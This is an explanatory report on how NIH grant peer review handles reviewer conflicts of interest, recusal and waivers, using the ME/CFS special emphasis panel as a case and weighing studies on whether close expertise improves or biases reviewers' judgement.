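These results probably apply to NIH to some degree, because AIBS used similar conflict rules and reviewed similar projects. But they come from one program in one year, and the rate of declaration varied widely. Reviewers declared all four conflicts on one panel and none of the five on another. AIBS caught the 66 conflicts before those reviewers could judge the applications, so the study shows how many an organization could miss if it relied on reviewers alone. Both methods may also have missed some conflicts, but we cannot estimate how many because Gallo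 and colleagues do not report how many conflicts both methods detected.

### Rivals, old friends and hoped-for favors

A search of CVs can find ties that leave a record, such as a shared employer or a joint paper. NIH's list of tests poorly covers the many ties that could sway a reviewer but leave no record.

The clearest gap is that the screening does not cover rivalry. Suppose two laboratories are racing to identify the same gene, and the leader of one is assigned to review the other's application. She gains if it fails, but the two have never worked together, so she passes every test in the table. The current page lists "working in the same scientific area" as generally not a conflict.

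The 2012 policy does treat competitors as conflicted in one situation. When an institute issues a request for applications, it sets aside money for research on a defined topic. Anyone with a major role in one of the resulting applications may not review the others, because they all compete for the same money. The rule would not cover the two laboratories racing for the gene if only one of them had answered the request.

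The rules can also allow old friends to review each other's applications. Two scientists who published together for 20 years may do so three years after they last worked together, unless one trained the other within the past ten years. Under the one-page chart, reviewers should contact the SRO if an application involves a "close personal friend". But the regulation's definition of a close relative doesn't include friends, and friends appear in neither the 2012 policy nor the current page, so a reviewer who has read only those documents might not think to mention a friendship.

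Loyalty to a school of thought is harder still to define. A reviewer who has spent her career defending one theory of a disease may gain no money when an application fails, but her reputation suffers if a rival theory wins. NIH's 2005 sheet listed "longstanding scientific or personal differences" with an applicant as a possible conflict. The 2012 policy and the current page do not include this criterion.

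The list doesn't cover favors a reviewer hopes for until they become concrete. A reviewer who wants a job in the applicant's department has a conflict once she interviews there, but not while she is only hoping for an invitation. Reviewers can also have an incentive to favor an applicant they have never spoken to. An assistant professor may expect the applicant to be asked for an opinion on her tenure, and another reviewer may know that the applicant sits on the study section that will judge the reviewer's next proposal.

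The regulation's general provisions can cover all four kinds of tie. A reviewer who feels unable to give objective advice must step aside, whatever the tie and however small the financial interest. A real conflict also includes any "other interest" likely to bias the evaluation, so an SRO could exclude the rival, the friend or the job seeker even without a specific test for those ties.

In practice, these rules work only for reviewers who recognize their own bias and admit it. A scientist who thinks a competing theory is worthless will probably regard a harsh score as accurate, and she can sign both certifications honestly. The chart helps a little by asking reviewers to speak up if they are uncomfortable or unsure whether they are unbiased, which is easier to admit than being unable to judge fairly. In the AIBS study, reviewers themselves declared four of the five conflicts in the "other"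 category, which included personal connections. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that some reviewers volunteer ties that a CV search would be unlikely to find.

The SRO can apply the reasonable-person test even if a reviewer hasn't declared a conflict, but only to an interest that she or the reviewer knows about. Applicants may know more about old feuds than she does. NIH's *Our Continued Commitment to Integrity and Fairness in Peer Review* (2026) directs anyone who suspects an undeclared conflict to the agency's integrity officers. But applicants have little information to support a suspicion, because SROs cannot tell investigators whether NIH treated a particular reviewer as conflicted.

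NIH could add rivalry to the list, but SROs would then have to decide who counts as a rival. A narrow definition would be easy to evade, while a broad one would exclude people for working on the same problem as the applicant, and they are often best able to tell whether the experiment will work.

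## What NIH does when most experts are conflicted

When a reviewer has a conflict, the scientific review officer (SRO) can exclude the reviewer from evaluating that application or send it to a different panel. Sally Amero, then NIH's review policy officer, described both options in NIH's *Conflict of Interest in Peer Review* (2019), a podcast for applicants. Both options work well when many other people understand the subject. In a narrow field, each exclusion leaves fewer specialists, and the SRO may have to choose between a reviewer who is close to the applicant and one who knows the science less well.

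### Leaving the room

The least disruptive remedy is to recuse one reviewer from one application and give her share of the reading to another member. Some conflicts are discovered only during the meeting. Amero said this happened at one she ran. The reviewer must then tell the SRO immediately and take no further part in that review. In such cases, NIH has also sent reviewers home or deferred the application to another panel.

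Recusal is no longer enough once too few specialists remain. Suppose a panel has six specialists in a subject and the SRO wants three of them to read an application. She falls short if four or more have conflicts. If each specialist has a conflict with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a shortfall is:

15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

The terms give the chances that exactly four, exactly five and all six specialists have conflicts.

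Independence is a poor assumption, because scientists share co-authors. An applicant who has published with one member of a research team has probably published with several others. The last column of the table shows an extreme case, in which four of the six specialists belong to one team and each applicant has ties to all four or to none.

| Chance that each specialist has a conflict | Shortfall if conflicts are independent | Shortfall if four specialists share their ties |
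|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 25% |
| 50% | 34% | 50% |
| 75% | 83% | 75% |

In the extreme case, the panel falls short exactly when the applicant has ties to the team, because conflicts among the other two specialists alone cannot cause a shortfall. At a 25% conflict rate, shared ties make a shortfall more than six times as likely, even though each specialist has conflicts no more often than before. At 75%, they make it slightly less likely, because some applicants then have no tie to any of the four team members.

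These probabilities are only illustrations. In the AIBS study of another funder's panels, an average of 1.4% of reviewers on the median panel had a conflict with each application, so recusing one person is usually enough. But that average includes reviewers from other specialties, who have little reason to know the applicant. The few who work on her subject probably have conflicts much more often.

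### One paper can exclude most of a field

Large collaborations create the shared ties that make the independent estimate too low. Suppose 40 of a field's 50 laboratory heads sign one research paper, which creates 780 pairs of conflicted scientists. If any of the 40 applies to NIH within three years, the other 39 are conflicted as recent coauthors. That leaves ten possible reviewers before the SRO has checked for any other tie, and those ten may be the people furthest from the field's main line of work.

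In 2000, NIH's Center for Scientific Review (CSR) observed in its newsletter, *Peer Review Notes*, that as consortia and shared databases spread, the most appropriate experts for an application frequently had a conflict of interest.

Under NIH's 2012 policy, a reviewer and an applicant may give data to the same consortium without creating a conflict, unless both have major roles in it. A reviewer may also work at an institution in the applicant's network if she takes no part in the network's research. Under the more lenient current guidance, NIH generally sees no conflict in belonging to the same research network as the applicant. Its exemption for "mega-multi-authored" papers also reduces conflicts.

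NIH's guidance does not specify how many authors make a paper "mega", and this matters in a small field. A paper with 15 authors is not enormous for modern biology, but if only 20 laboratories study the subject, it can disqualify most of the people who run them. Reviewers run short when the people who signed a paper make up a large share of the field, but the exemption depends on how many of them there are. It may therefore help large fields most, although they have the least need for it.

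### Temporary reviewers, mail reviewers and neighboring fields

If the panel's specialists have conflicts, the SRO can invite a temporary reviewer, who joins the discussion and votes like any other member. But she has to pass the same conflict tests, and in a small field she may have co-authored the same consortium paper as the member she replaces.

A mail reviewer sends in a written critique, scores for the parts of the application and a preliminary overall score, but does not attend the meeting. Under the NIH policy, SROs check her mainly for conflicts with the applications she is assigned, rather than with every application before the panel. This helps when a scientist has ties to several of the panel's applications but none to the one that needs her expertise. She still cannot serve if she has a major role in another application before the same panel, because she could help it by scoring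 a competitor low.

The panel cannot question a mail reviewer, and she gives no final score. If a member raises a technical question, as the chemist did in NIH's mock study section, and only the mail reviewer knows the answer, the panel has to vote without it. She also cannot correct a colleague who misreads her critique. The panel has only her written critique during the discussion, when reviewers change their minds.

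The SRO can also recruit people who know the methods but have never worked on the subject. An immunologist can judge whether a blood test is sound without having studied the disease it is meant to detect. She is unlikely to have published with the applicant or to be competing for the same result. But she may not know which earlier findings other laboratories failed to reproduce, or how hard it is to find suitable patients.

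A reviewer with no personal tie to an applicant may also think the subject isn't worth studying, and that view can decide the outcome in advance. #MEAction's *Canada*, a page from a patient advocacy group, describes a proposal to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research on myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), a disabling long-term illness whose cause is unknown. According to the group, the reviewers rejected it because they did not consider ME/CFS a real illness. This is an advocate's account of a different country's agency, so it is weak evidence about NIH.

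### A different panel for a member's own application

When a standing member applies for a grant, section 52h.5(d) of the HHS regulation requires "another qualified review group" to judge her application. Leaving the room would not solve the problem, because the remaining reviewers are her regular colleagues. NIH applies the same rule when a member has a major role in someone else's application, and extends it to special emphasis panels that meet regularly.

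NIH has gone back and forth on the second of these cases. Until 1999, if an application named a panel member as a consultant, the entire study section had a conflict with it. The agency then relaxed the rule so that only the consultant had to leave the room, according to the NIH newsletter. By 2012 NIH was counting consultants among the people with major roles, so their own panel could no longer review the application. The stricter rule removes the temptation to favor a colleague, but it also moves the application away from the study section that NIH would otherwise have considered the best match.

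Scientists have long complained that this rule penalizes people for serving. When NIH revised the Code of Federal Regulations in 2004, two commenters objected that the rule was too restrictive, that it implied panels could not be objective, and that it put members at a disadvantage and would lead people to refuse to serve. NIH kept the rule, replying that all the available data contradicted the claim that members were at a disadvantage.

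Those data came from an analysis by CSR staff and members of the center's advisory committee. Ellie Ehrenfeld, then CSR's director, summarized it in the NIH newsletter. Study section members won funding at a relatively high rate, and their scores were similar during and after their service.

The high success rate proves little, since NIH chooses members partly because they are good at winning grants. The comparison of scores during and after service is more useful because it covers members under both arrangements. It suggests that alternate panels were not systematically harsher, but it cannot show that they were equally discerning. A panel that understood the work less well might overrate some applications and underrate others, leaving the average score unchanged.

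When no other study section has the expertise either, CSR sets up a special emphasis panel, according to *First-Level Peer Review*, a guide from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Some of these panels have "Member Conflict" in their names. One on NIH's list covers population and public health approaches to HIV/AIDS, a large field, so NIH doesn't reserve these panels for obscure subjects.

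Reviewers on a member conflict panel do not meet the applicant three times a year, and the SRO can choose them to fit her application. But they still come from her field, and if they expect to send their own applications to her standing panel after she returns to it, they have a reason to treat her gently. The SRO could avoid this by recruiting people who would never apply to that panel, but those people would usually know less about the work.

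### Waivers

If the SRO cannot find a suitable replacement, NIH can let a conflicted reviewer take part. For a real conflict, the reviewer must meet two conditions set by the HHS regulation.

The first condition is that there are "no other practical means for securing appropriate expert advice" on the application. The word "practical" leaves some room for judgement, so the SRO does not have to prove that nobody else could review the application, but a long search for a substitute does not by itself satisfy the condition. The condition is most likely to be met in a small field, since in a large one there is nearly always someone else to ask.

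The second condition is that the conflict is "not so substantial as to be likely to affect the integrity of the advice". The regulation defines a real conflict as one that is likely to bias the reviewer, but it also treats some ties as real conflicts automatically, and those can meet this condition. For example, a reviewer who earned $10,500 from the applicant's university last year has a real conflict even if everyone who knows her is sure it makes no difference. A waiver makes sense for her, but much less sense for a reviewer who has admitted that she cannot be objective, or whose SRO has concluded that she is likely to be biased.

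The test for waiving an apparent conflict is looser. NIH may do so if it would be "difficult or impractical to carry out the review otherwise" and the reviewer's participation would not impair the integrity of the process. Because the review only has to be difficult without the reviewer, the SRO need not show that every practical alternative has failed. The lower bar is reasonable because the SRO has already decided that the interest probably won't bias the reviewer, so the remaining risk is that outsiders will distrust the result.

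The regulation lets NIH's director grant waivers. The director has delegated this power to the deputy director for extramural research, who oversees NIH's grants to outside institutions, and NIH policy prohibits delegating it further. The SRO, or another official whom an institute designates, must explain the circumstances in writing and get written approval before the meeting. Otherwise, the SRO must exclude the reviewer. The deputy director may consider waivers for ties between one reviewer and one application, and for recent co-authorship of papers with many authors, but cannot waive anything that the law forbids.

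This procedure keeps the decision away from the SRO, who might persuade herself that a conflict of interest was harmless when under pressure to complete a panel. It also makes a waiver slow to obtain. An SRO handling dozens of applications will often find it easier to invite a less expert reviewer than to argue for the best one before a senior official. The 2012 policy includes no count of waivers and does not require NIH to publish one, so we cannot tell from it how often NIH uses them.

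NIH has also dealt with shortages by narrowing what counts as a conflict. In 1999, for example, it issued a "blanket waiver" for separate campuses and schools of the same university. A general change like this spares SROs from arguing each case, but it also applies in large fields, where the SRO could have found a reviewer with no connection to the university.

### Chronic fatigue syndrome and the 2017 call for research centers

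NIH uses several of these remedies in ME/CFS research, a small field. It sends nearly all applications on the disease to one recurring special emphasis panel. *The Peer Review Process for All Applications*, which NIH had online in 2008, explains that SROs assemble this panel afresh for each round to suit the applications received. CSR's current description, *Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, lists 19 disciplines that may be relevant, from virology and genetics to psychiatry and physical therapy.

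There are few applications to review. Health Rising, a patient-run website, counted 20 individual grant applications in 2011, 30 in 2012 and 13 in 2016.

Patients had complained for years that people who knew nothing about ME/CFS were judging these applications. Jennie Spotila, a patient advocate, checked the complaint against the panel's rosters, and the journalist David Tuller republished her analysis in his blog series, *Trial By Error* (Tuller and Spotila, 2019). She counted reviewers as experts if they had at least one publication on ME/CFS, or one NIH grant to study it, when they served. Her data cover 62 meetings from 2000 to 2018.

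| | Before November 2010 | From November 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 36 | 26 |
| Seats | 605 | 231 |
| Seats held by ME/CFS experts | 11% | 61% |
| Meetings with no ME/CFS expert | 8 | 0 |
| Seats held by specialists in psychology or psychiatry, sleep, or disorders of the face and jaw | 45.5% | 14.7% |

The complaint was largely accurate for the earlier panels, although those panels also handled fibromyalgia and sometimes jaw disorders, which explains why they included some of the pain researchers and dentists. In November 2010 NIH limited the panel to ME/CFS, and experts have held most of the seats since.

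Spotila's definition is a rough guide to who could judge the science. It counts as an expert a pelvic pain specialist who had co-authored one paper on ME/CFS but done no research on it. It leaves out an immunologist with no ME/CFS papers, who might be the best person to assess an immunology project. One psychologist had worked on the disease for over fifteen years and had served 15 times, more than any other expert, but Spotila doubted that he could properly evaluate computational biology or advanced imaging.

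Although each roster was new, the same few experts also kept returning. Of the 58 who served, 35 filled 89% of the expert seats, and four filled nearly a quarter. When one of these regulars applies for a grant, the application may create an apparent conflict for the recurring panel itself under the 2012 policy, and the SRO then has to find suitable reviewers outside the small group the panel relies on.

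In 2017 NIH issued a request for applications to run two or three ME/CFS research centers and a center to manage their data. Because it was a request for applications, nobody with a major role in one application could review competing ones without a waiver. This rule makes reviewers especially hard to find in a small field, because a rare opportunity for a large grant encourages most specialists to apply at once. In an ordinary round, some apply while others review, and they can switch roles later.

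Spotila described the resulting panel in *NIH's management of conflict of interest*, a week before it met. Ten groups had applied for the research centers. The panel had 26 members, but many of the best-known researchers were missing, including Maureen Hanson, Nancy Klimas and Ian Lipkin. They had reportedly applied.

Spotila was also concerned about the experts who remained. Several had published or collaborated with applicants, in some cases outside the three-year limit, and one worked at an applicant's institution. Under the rules, a conflicted reviewer would leave the room for one application but could still score its competitors. Spotila asked what would stop the reviewer from marking them down.

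Richard Nakamura, CSR's director at the time, replied that SROs and panel chairs learn to notice when one reviewer's scores differ from the others'. The group then has to discuss why, and members can speak up if they think someone is trying to skew the review. He added that anyone who knows a field or its researchers could have some bias, so NIH aimed to minimize and manage conflicts.

His answer is convincing for crude sabotage, because a reader who gives an application a 7 when the other two give it a 2 will have to explain herself. It is less convincing for a reviewer who scores each rival one point too harshly and can give a plausible technical reason. Other specialists might recognize a weak reason, but the call had kept many of them off the panel. Outsiders also could not check how well the safeguard worked, since NIH does not disclose who had to leave the room.

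By Spotila's later count, experts made up 37% of the final roster, well below the average of 61% since 2010. She thought the panel must have been hard to assemble because so many experts had joined at least one of the fifteen proposals it reviewed. If the panel still had about 26 members, though, around ten were experts, which is more than the average of five or six per meeting since 2010.

But they had far more to read. Health Rising reported after the awards that at least three reviewers scored each application, according to NIH's Vicky Whittemore, so fifteen proposals would have needed at least 45 critiques. Ten experts would have had to write four or five each to cover them all, and their conflicts would have limited which ones they could take. Some proposals probably had at least one reviewer who had never worked on the disease.

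It is harder to establish whether that harmed any applicant. Health Rising cites another of Spotila's analyses, which found that ME/CFS applications succeeded at well above the usual NIH rate from 2011 to 2015. This is good evidence that the panel was not hostile in those years. But experts held most of the seats then, so the result is weak evidence about panels where they were a minority.

The share of experts also stayed low after the call. Tuller and Spotila report that experts held fewer than half the seats at all four meetings after July 2017, and that the April 2018 panel had one expert and seven other reviewers. The ban on applicants reviewing their rivals did not apply to ordinary applications, so it cannot explain these rosters. Ordinary conflicts may have kept some experts away, and others may have declined. A single SRO oversaw all four panels, so she may also have changed how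 she recruited.

NIH told Spotila in 2013 that it did not post the panel's rosters because some earlier reviewers had received threats. It then denied her freedom of information request, and she spent two years on appeals. CSR agreed to publish the rosters in 2016. It now lists the panel's members on an aggregate roster for a larger group of panels, which better protects individual reviewers but makes it harder for anyone outside NIH to repeat her count.

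## Whether close expertise improves or biases judgement

Some review panels, including some for ME/CFS, have few specialists. Whether this harms applicants depends on how closeness to a subject affects a reviewer's judgement. A specialist may spot a flaw that others would miss, but she may also want the money to go to her own field. Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured both effects on NIH study sections and concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, meaning that they are at least as large.

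An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains the method and gives detailed estimates. Li revised parts of the analysis before publication, so the draft is more reliable for the direction and rough size of the effects than for their exact values.

### Telling expertise from bias

A panel may fund more applications from its reviewers' own fields even if the reviewers are perfectly fair, so this pattern alone does not prove favoritism. Panels reject most applications, so they need good evidence to support one. A specialist can vouch for a strong application in her field with more confidence than an outsider can.

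Li separates the two effects with a simple model. A panel should fund an application if its expected quality is above a threshold, *U*. A reviewer from the applicant's field can estimate that quality more precisely, but she also gets a personal benefit, *B*, if the application is funded, so she recommends anything she rates above *U* − *B*.

Suppose the funding bar is a quality score of 6 and an expert reviewer's bias is worth 1 point, so she recommends every application she rates above 5. If the panel follows her advice, it gains from her more accurate estimates but also funds applications between 5 and 6, which fall below the bar. It should still follow her advice as long as the applications she recommends average above 6. If her bias pulls that average below 6, the panel does better to ignore her, but it then loses her knowledge too.

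The model predicts that bias raises an applicant's chances by a fixed amount, whatever the quality of the application. Expertise makes the panel's decisions follow quality more closely, which helps strong applications and hurts weak ones. In simplified form, Li estimated this equation:

chance of funding = *a*₁ × (number of related standing members) + *a*₂ × (quality, if any standing member is related) + *a*₃ × quality + *a*₄ × (number of related reviewers of either kind) + controls

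Here *a*₁ measures bias and *a*₂ measures the extra information that close reviewers bring.

### How Li measured closeness and quality

Li matched R01 applications to the attendance lists of the study sections that reviewed them. Her data cover 93,558 applications that 36,785 investigators submitted between 1992 and 2005. The average meeting had 17 standing members, whom she calls "permanent", and 13 temporary reviewers.

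She counted a reviewer as "related" to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She did not count applicants' citations of reviewers because applicants could cite likely reviewers strategically. The average applicant had two related reviewers at the meeting. NIH had already excluded current colleagues and recent co-authors, so the study is mainly about reviewers and applicants who share an intellectual interest.

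Better scientists get cited more often, so a count of related reviewers would partly measure the applicant's ability. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of related reviewers but different numbers of related standing members. For example, one applicant might have been cited by a standing member and another by a temporary reviewer. The two applicants should be about equally well known, but the first is related to a more influential reviewer.

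Standing members had more influence partly because they were assigned more applications, typically eight to ten per meeting compared with one or two for a temporary reviewer. They also attended every discussion and knew one another from earlier meetings. Li tested this influence using almost 5,000 people who had served in both roles. Applicants whom these reviewers had cited were more likely to win funding when the reviewers were standing members.

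The comparison works only if standing and temporary reviewers are otherwise similar. They had similar publication records, and 40% of the temporary reviewers at a given meeting later became standing members. But an SRO might invite a temporary reviewer because no standing member knew a less prominent applicant's work. Applicants with ties to temporary reviewers would then tend to be weaker. Li found only slight evidence of this. Applicants with two related temporary reviewers had fewer past publications, but by less than 5% of a standard deviation.

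As a further check, she compared the same applicant's results at different meetings. One more related reviewer of either kind raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points.

Quality was harder to measure, because Li needed a method that also worked for rejected applications. R01 applicants usually have to present substantial preliminary results, which they often publish whether or not they win the grant. Li looked for papers by the applicant that appeared within a year of the review and matched the wording of the application's title, then counted their citations up to 2008. The grant was very unlikely to have paid for this research, given how long it takes to receive an award and publish a paper.

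She also tested whether funding itself inflated the measure of quality. NIH's institutes have different budgets, so when two applications get the same score at the same meeting, one can be funded and the other not. In such cases, the funded applicants' papers did not have systematically more citations than the unfunded applicants' papers, so funding did not seem to inflate the measure.

### The size of each effect

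Before any adjustment, each related standing member was associated with an increase of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of funding, compared with an average chance of 21.4%. The increase fell to 1.5 points once Li controlled for the applicant's record, and to 0.7 points once she compared only applicants with the same total number of related reviewers. Most of the apparent advantage of being known to the panel therefore came from being a stronger or better-known scientist.

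Li attributed about 0.5 points to bias, as much as an applicant would gain if quality rose by a quarter of a standard deviation.

The information effect was also large. An extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 0.67 percentage points for an applicant with a related temporary reviewer, and by 1.09 percentage points for one with a related standing member. The panel's response to quality was about 60% stronger when the related reviewer was a standing member, who had more influence. One passage in the draft describes these as the effects of a standard deviation (302 citations), but Li's other calculations only work if the unit is 100 citations.

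To compare the costs and benefits, Li simulated the decisions panels would have made if they had treated applicants with related standing members like applicants without them, keeping the number of awards at each meeting the same. About 2,500 applications changed status, half of them from winning to losing, so roughly 5% of the 24,404 grants would have gone to someone else. The new set of grants produced 2 to 3% fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), an article about the published study, puts the loss in quality at about 3%.

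This net benefit is small, and much smaller than the differences between panels. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised an application's chance of funding by about 6.3% at the median panel and 13.3% at a panel in the 75th percentile. At between a quarter and a third of panels, better applications were less likely to win. Li suggests that some of these panels may have been pursuing other goals, such as supporting new investigators.

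In the simulation without close ties, the figure for the median panel fell from 6.3% to 4.7%. An application's chances may therefore depend more on which panel reviews it than on whether a panel member works in the applicant's area.

### What Li's measure leaves out

Famous scientists may get cited partly because they are famous. If reviewers favor them for the same reason, the later citations will make the favoritism look like good judgement. Li reduces this problem by comparing applicants with the same number of related reviewers, who should be similarly well known.

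Specialists might also recognize good work that the rest of their field undervalues, and Li would then mistake their insight for bias. She replies that decisions about related applicants would then match citations less closely, when in fact they matched them more closely. This answers the objection well for the typical application, but less well for the rare project that everyone ignores for ten years, particularly as her citation counts stop three years after the last applications. NIH may also want things that citations do not measure, such as a wider range of investigators.

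Li's measure captures research the applicant had nearly finished at the time of review, not the work the grant would have paid for. Two applicants with equally successful preliminary papers get the same quality score, even if one proposes an obvious next step and the other a risky experiment that might transform the field. A rejected applicant may also abandon a project before publishing the early results, which would make the application look worse than it was. The comparison of applications with equal scores is evidence against this, but only for scores that some institutes could afford to fund and others could not, so it tells us little about applications that every institute rejected.

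Li's data are from 1992 to 2005, when institutes funded applications almost strictly in order of score, with fewer than 4% out of order. A panel's bias and insight therefore both directly affected which applications won funding. About a quarter of the applications in Li's sample were funded, roughly twice the overall NIH rate in fiscal year 2025.

Li found larger effects on funding than on scores, and she suggests that reviewers pay more attention to quality, and favor their own area more, when an application is close to the cutoff. The applications near today's cutoff are probably all very good. A specialist's knowledge and loyalties may both matter more in choosing among them, and the old data don't show which has grown more.

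Li could study only scientists who submitted applications. In the American Economic Association article, she describes a student from a minority group or a rural institution who sees a "clubby" field and decides not to enter it. In *When the Experts Are Biased* (Love, Kellogg School of Management), she adds that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their research and applications. Her simulation keeps the pool of applicants fixed, so it leaves out these effects. If favoritism drove away people whose work would have added 3% to the citations from NIH grants, that loss would cancel the benefit she found.

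### An experiment in which closer reviewers were harsher

In Li's study, close reviewers helped applicants on average. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite from an experiment at a US medical school. The researchers arranged for the school to assign reviewers at random in a grant competition on endocrine-related disease.

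They recruited 142 scientists from the school, only some of whom worked on the disease. Each scored 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random, for a total of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them, and applicants did not know who their reviewers were. Random assignment matters because an SRO normally chooses specialists for particular applications, and those applications may differ from the rest.

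Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. On a 10-point scale, the closest reviewers scored proposals about 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones. That gap is large, because scores had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points after the researchers removed average differences between proposals and between reviewers. When they simulated a ranking that used only the closest reviewers, proposals moved by more than 30 places on average.

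Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Distant reviewers might simply know less. Their scores would then be less precise, but they would not be higher on average.
- Close reviewers might have private interests. They could mark down a competitor who threatened to draw money and attention away from their own work, or mark up a proposal that would bring attention to their field.
- Close reviewers might notice more of what is in a proposal, including more of its problems.

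The third explanation, that specialists were harsher because they could see more ways for the research to fail, fitted best. The paper reports that the overall pattern was inconsistent with private interests. The specialists' ranking also appeared more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group, especially among the best proposals.

Harsh scoring by specialists is a problem only when some applications get specialists and others do not. Suppose a panel receives two equally good applications. One is in a popular area and gets three specialists, while the other is in a small field where most specialists have conflicts, so it gets three generalists. If the experiment's results carried over to NIH, the second application would receive better preliminary scores because its reviewers would miss its problems. Strict recusal could therefore help a weak applicant in a small field, although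 most complaints about inexpert panels come from applicants who expect such panels to hurt them.

The 1.1-point figure may not apply directly to NIH. It comes from reviewers working alone, who scored short, single-author proposals of new ideas at the first stage of a competition. An R01 application contains preliminary results that can resolve some of a specialist's doubts, and a panel can discuss the rest. The high success rate of ME/CFS applications in the years when experts dominated their panel also suggests that applications can do well with specialist reviewers.

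### Better predictions, but too much optimism

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, had each reviewer's own score, whereas Li had only the panel's average because NIH destroyed individual scores after its meetings. Their data covered 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of research, from 2012 to 2018.

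The study measured expertise by using a language model to compare each proposal's title and summary with the reviewer's earlier publications. It then followed the funded projects for at least five years and recorded publications, citations, citations relative to the field, and attention outside academia.

Reviewers' scores as a whole did not predict these outcomes well. Specialists' scores, however, were strong predictors on all four measures, while non-specialists' scores were not. Specialists also had more influence on funding decisions. Reviewers who had published in *Science* and *Nature* had more influence too, but their scores were no better at predicting success. A distinguished scientist from a neighboring field may therefore be a poor substitute for a less famous specialist.

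Franzoni and colleagues also compared how a reviewer's score ranked a proposal with how its results ranked it, and found that specialists made larger errors on average. This is compatible with the first finding, because a reviewer can put projects in roughly the right order and still expect too much from the ones she likes. Specialists were generally accurate when they gave low scores but made large errors when they gave high ones. A taste for novel, risky research did not seem to explain this. Specialists may have overestimated the importance of their own field, looked for evidence that confirmed their views, or deliberately promoted their area, but the researchers did not test these possibilities.

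The finding about low scores needs some care because only funded projects have results to measure. A proposal that a specialist disliked enters this part of the data only if it won funding anyway. Franzoni and colleagues corrected for this statistically using reviewers' workloads. The correction depends on the plausible assumption that a busy reviewer makes the funding decision noisier but has no effect on how good the research turns out to be. The foundation also did not assign reviewers at random, and specialists may have received more mainstream proposals, which are easier to judge.

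Their summary of Li's published results also differs from her model's prediction. They report that panels with related standing members were better at identifying strong applications, but no better at identifying weak ones. At the Danish foundation, specialists were most reliable when they judged a project negatively. Specialists brought useful information in both studies, but the studies differ on whether it was more useful for finding good projects or for rejecting bad ones.

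### Shared fields, personal ties and rivalry

The studies measured closeness in different ways, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

| Study | A reviewer is close if | Effect on favorability | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | She has recently cited the applicant | More favorable | Funding follows later citations more closely |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Her expertise overlaps with the proposal | Harsher | Rankings appear more meaningful, especially near the top |
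| Franzoni and colleagues | Her publications resemble the proposal | Too optimistic when she gives high scores | Scores predict results, but high scores have large errors |

Scientists often cite work because they find it useful, so Li's related reviewers may agree with the applicant more often than others in the field do. A measure of subject overlap also includes specialists who know the applicant's work well and think it is wrong. Li's reviewers knew whose application they were judging, so they could reward a person they respected. In the medical school experiment, reviewers could respond only to the proposal, unless they guessed who had written it.

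Li's estimate of bias is based on what happens when close reviewers have more influence on a panel. Their extra influence helped applicants, so they were not harsher overall than outsiders, even in a way that the panel's average might hide. Discussion may be part of the reason, since a specialist can list six problems in her critique and then tell the panel that only one of them matters.

Some of the bias Li found may come from friendship rather than from a preference for a kind of research. Old friends and former collaborators could still review one another in her data, and because former collaborators are likely to cite each other, citations cannot separate the two explanations.

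Li's estimate of 0.5 points is an average, so it does not separate the effects of allies and rivals. Suppose 80% of related standing members raised an applicant's chances by 1 point, while the other 20% were competitors who lowered them by 1.5 points. The average would still be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. A field could therefore show a small positive bias overall even if applicants whose rivals read their work were seriously harmed.

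Boudreau and colleagues found that private interests did not explain the low scores in their experiment, which is somewhat reassuring. But the experiment hid the authors' names, which removed much of what makes rivalry dangerous. A reviewer at NIH knows exactly which laboratory would gain from the grant, and she may know that it is six months ahead of her own.

### What this means for strict recusal

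NIH seems right not to treat work in the same scientific area as a conflict. Li estimates that ignoring close intellectual ties would slightly reduce the quality of the research NIH funds. The Novo Nordisk results suggest that the loss could be larger if specialists were replaced by reviewers who knew little about the subject, since only the specialists' scores predicted success. An SRO should usually choose a specialist with no personal tie to the applicant over an eminent generalist.

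None of this justifies letting a current collaborator vote. She may know things other reviewers don't, such as whether the applicant's laboratory keeps careful records. But she may also share in the credit or the money, and in Li's model, enough bias can make even a very well-informed recommendation worthless. Li's results come from panels that already excluded such collaborators, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if NIH allowed collaborators to take part.

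The evidence supports caution in how an SRO identifies rivals. A low score from a specialist is weak evidence of sabotage if specialists tend to give lower scores anyway. An SRO who removed harsh reviewers could lose the most careful readers. It would be better to ask whether a reviewer stands to gain from a particular applicant's failure, for instance because both laboratories are about to publish the same result.

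NIH could also try to use a conflicted specialist's knowledge without giving her a vote. She might answer factual questions about a method and then leave before the panel discussed the application's merit. This would remove her direct effect on the average score, but her answers could still be slanted. In Li's model, the biased reviewer does damage only through her advice, because she never makes the decision herself. The panel cannot easily check that advice because it invited her for knowing more than its members do. Her advice is therefore safest on questions the panel can verify, such as whether another laboratory has published a failed replication, and least safe on whether the project is worth funding.

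## Leaks and collusion among reviewers

A reviewer who understands an NIH application well enough to judge it could usually copy it. Applications often contain unpublished results and a detailed plan for several years of research, and reviewers may be working on the same problem. Panel members can also find out who is writing the critiques and what the early scores are, which would help an applicant who wanted to influence the result.

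### What reviewers must keep secret

NIH rules, last updated in May 2025, bar reviewers from sharing an application, the meeting materials or anything about the panel's deliberations with anyone outside the review. Reviewers also may not discuss an application with a panel member who has declared a conflict with it. They may not use what they read for their own benefit or pass it on for someone else's.

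Applicants should not contact reviewers about the review, send them data or try to access NIH's review system. NIH accepts that applicants and reviewers often have other professional dealings during a review, so they can continue with a joint workshop, for example, as long as they do not discuss the application.

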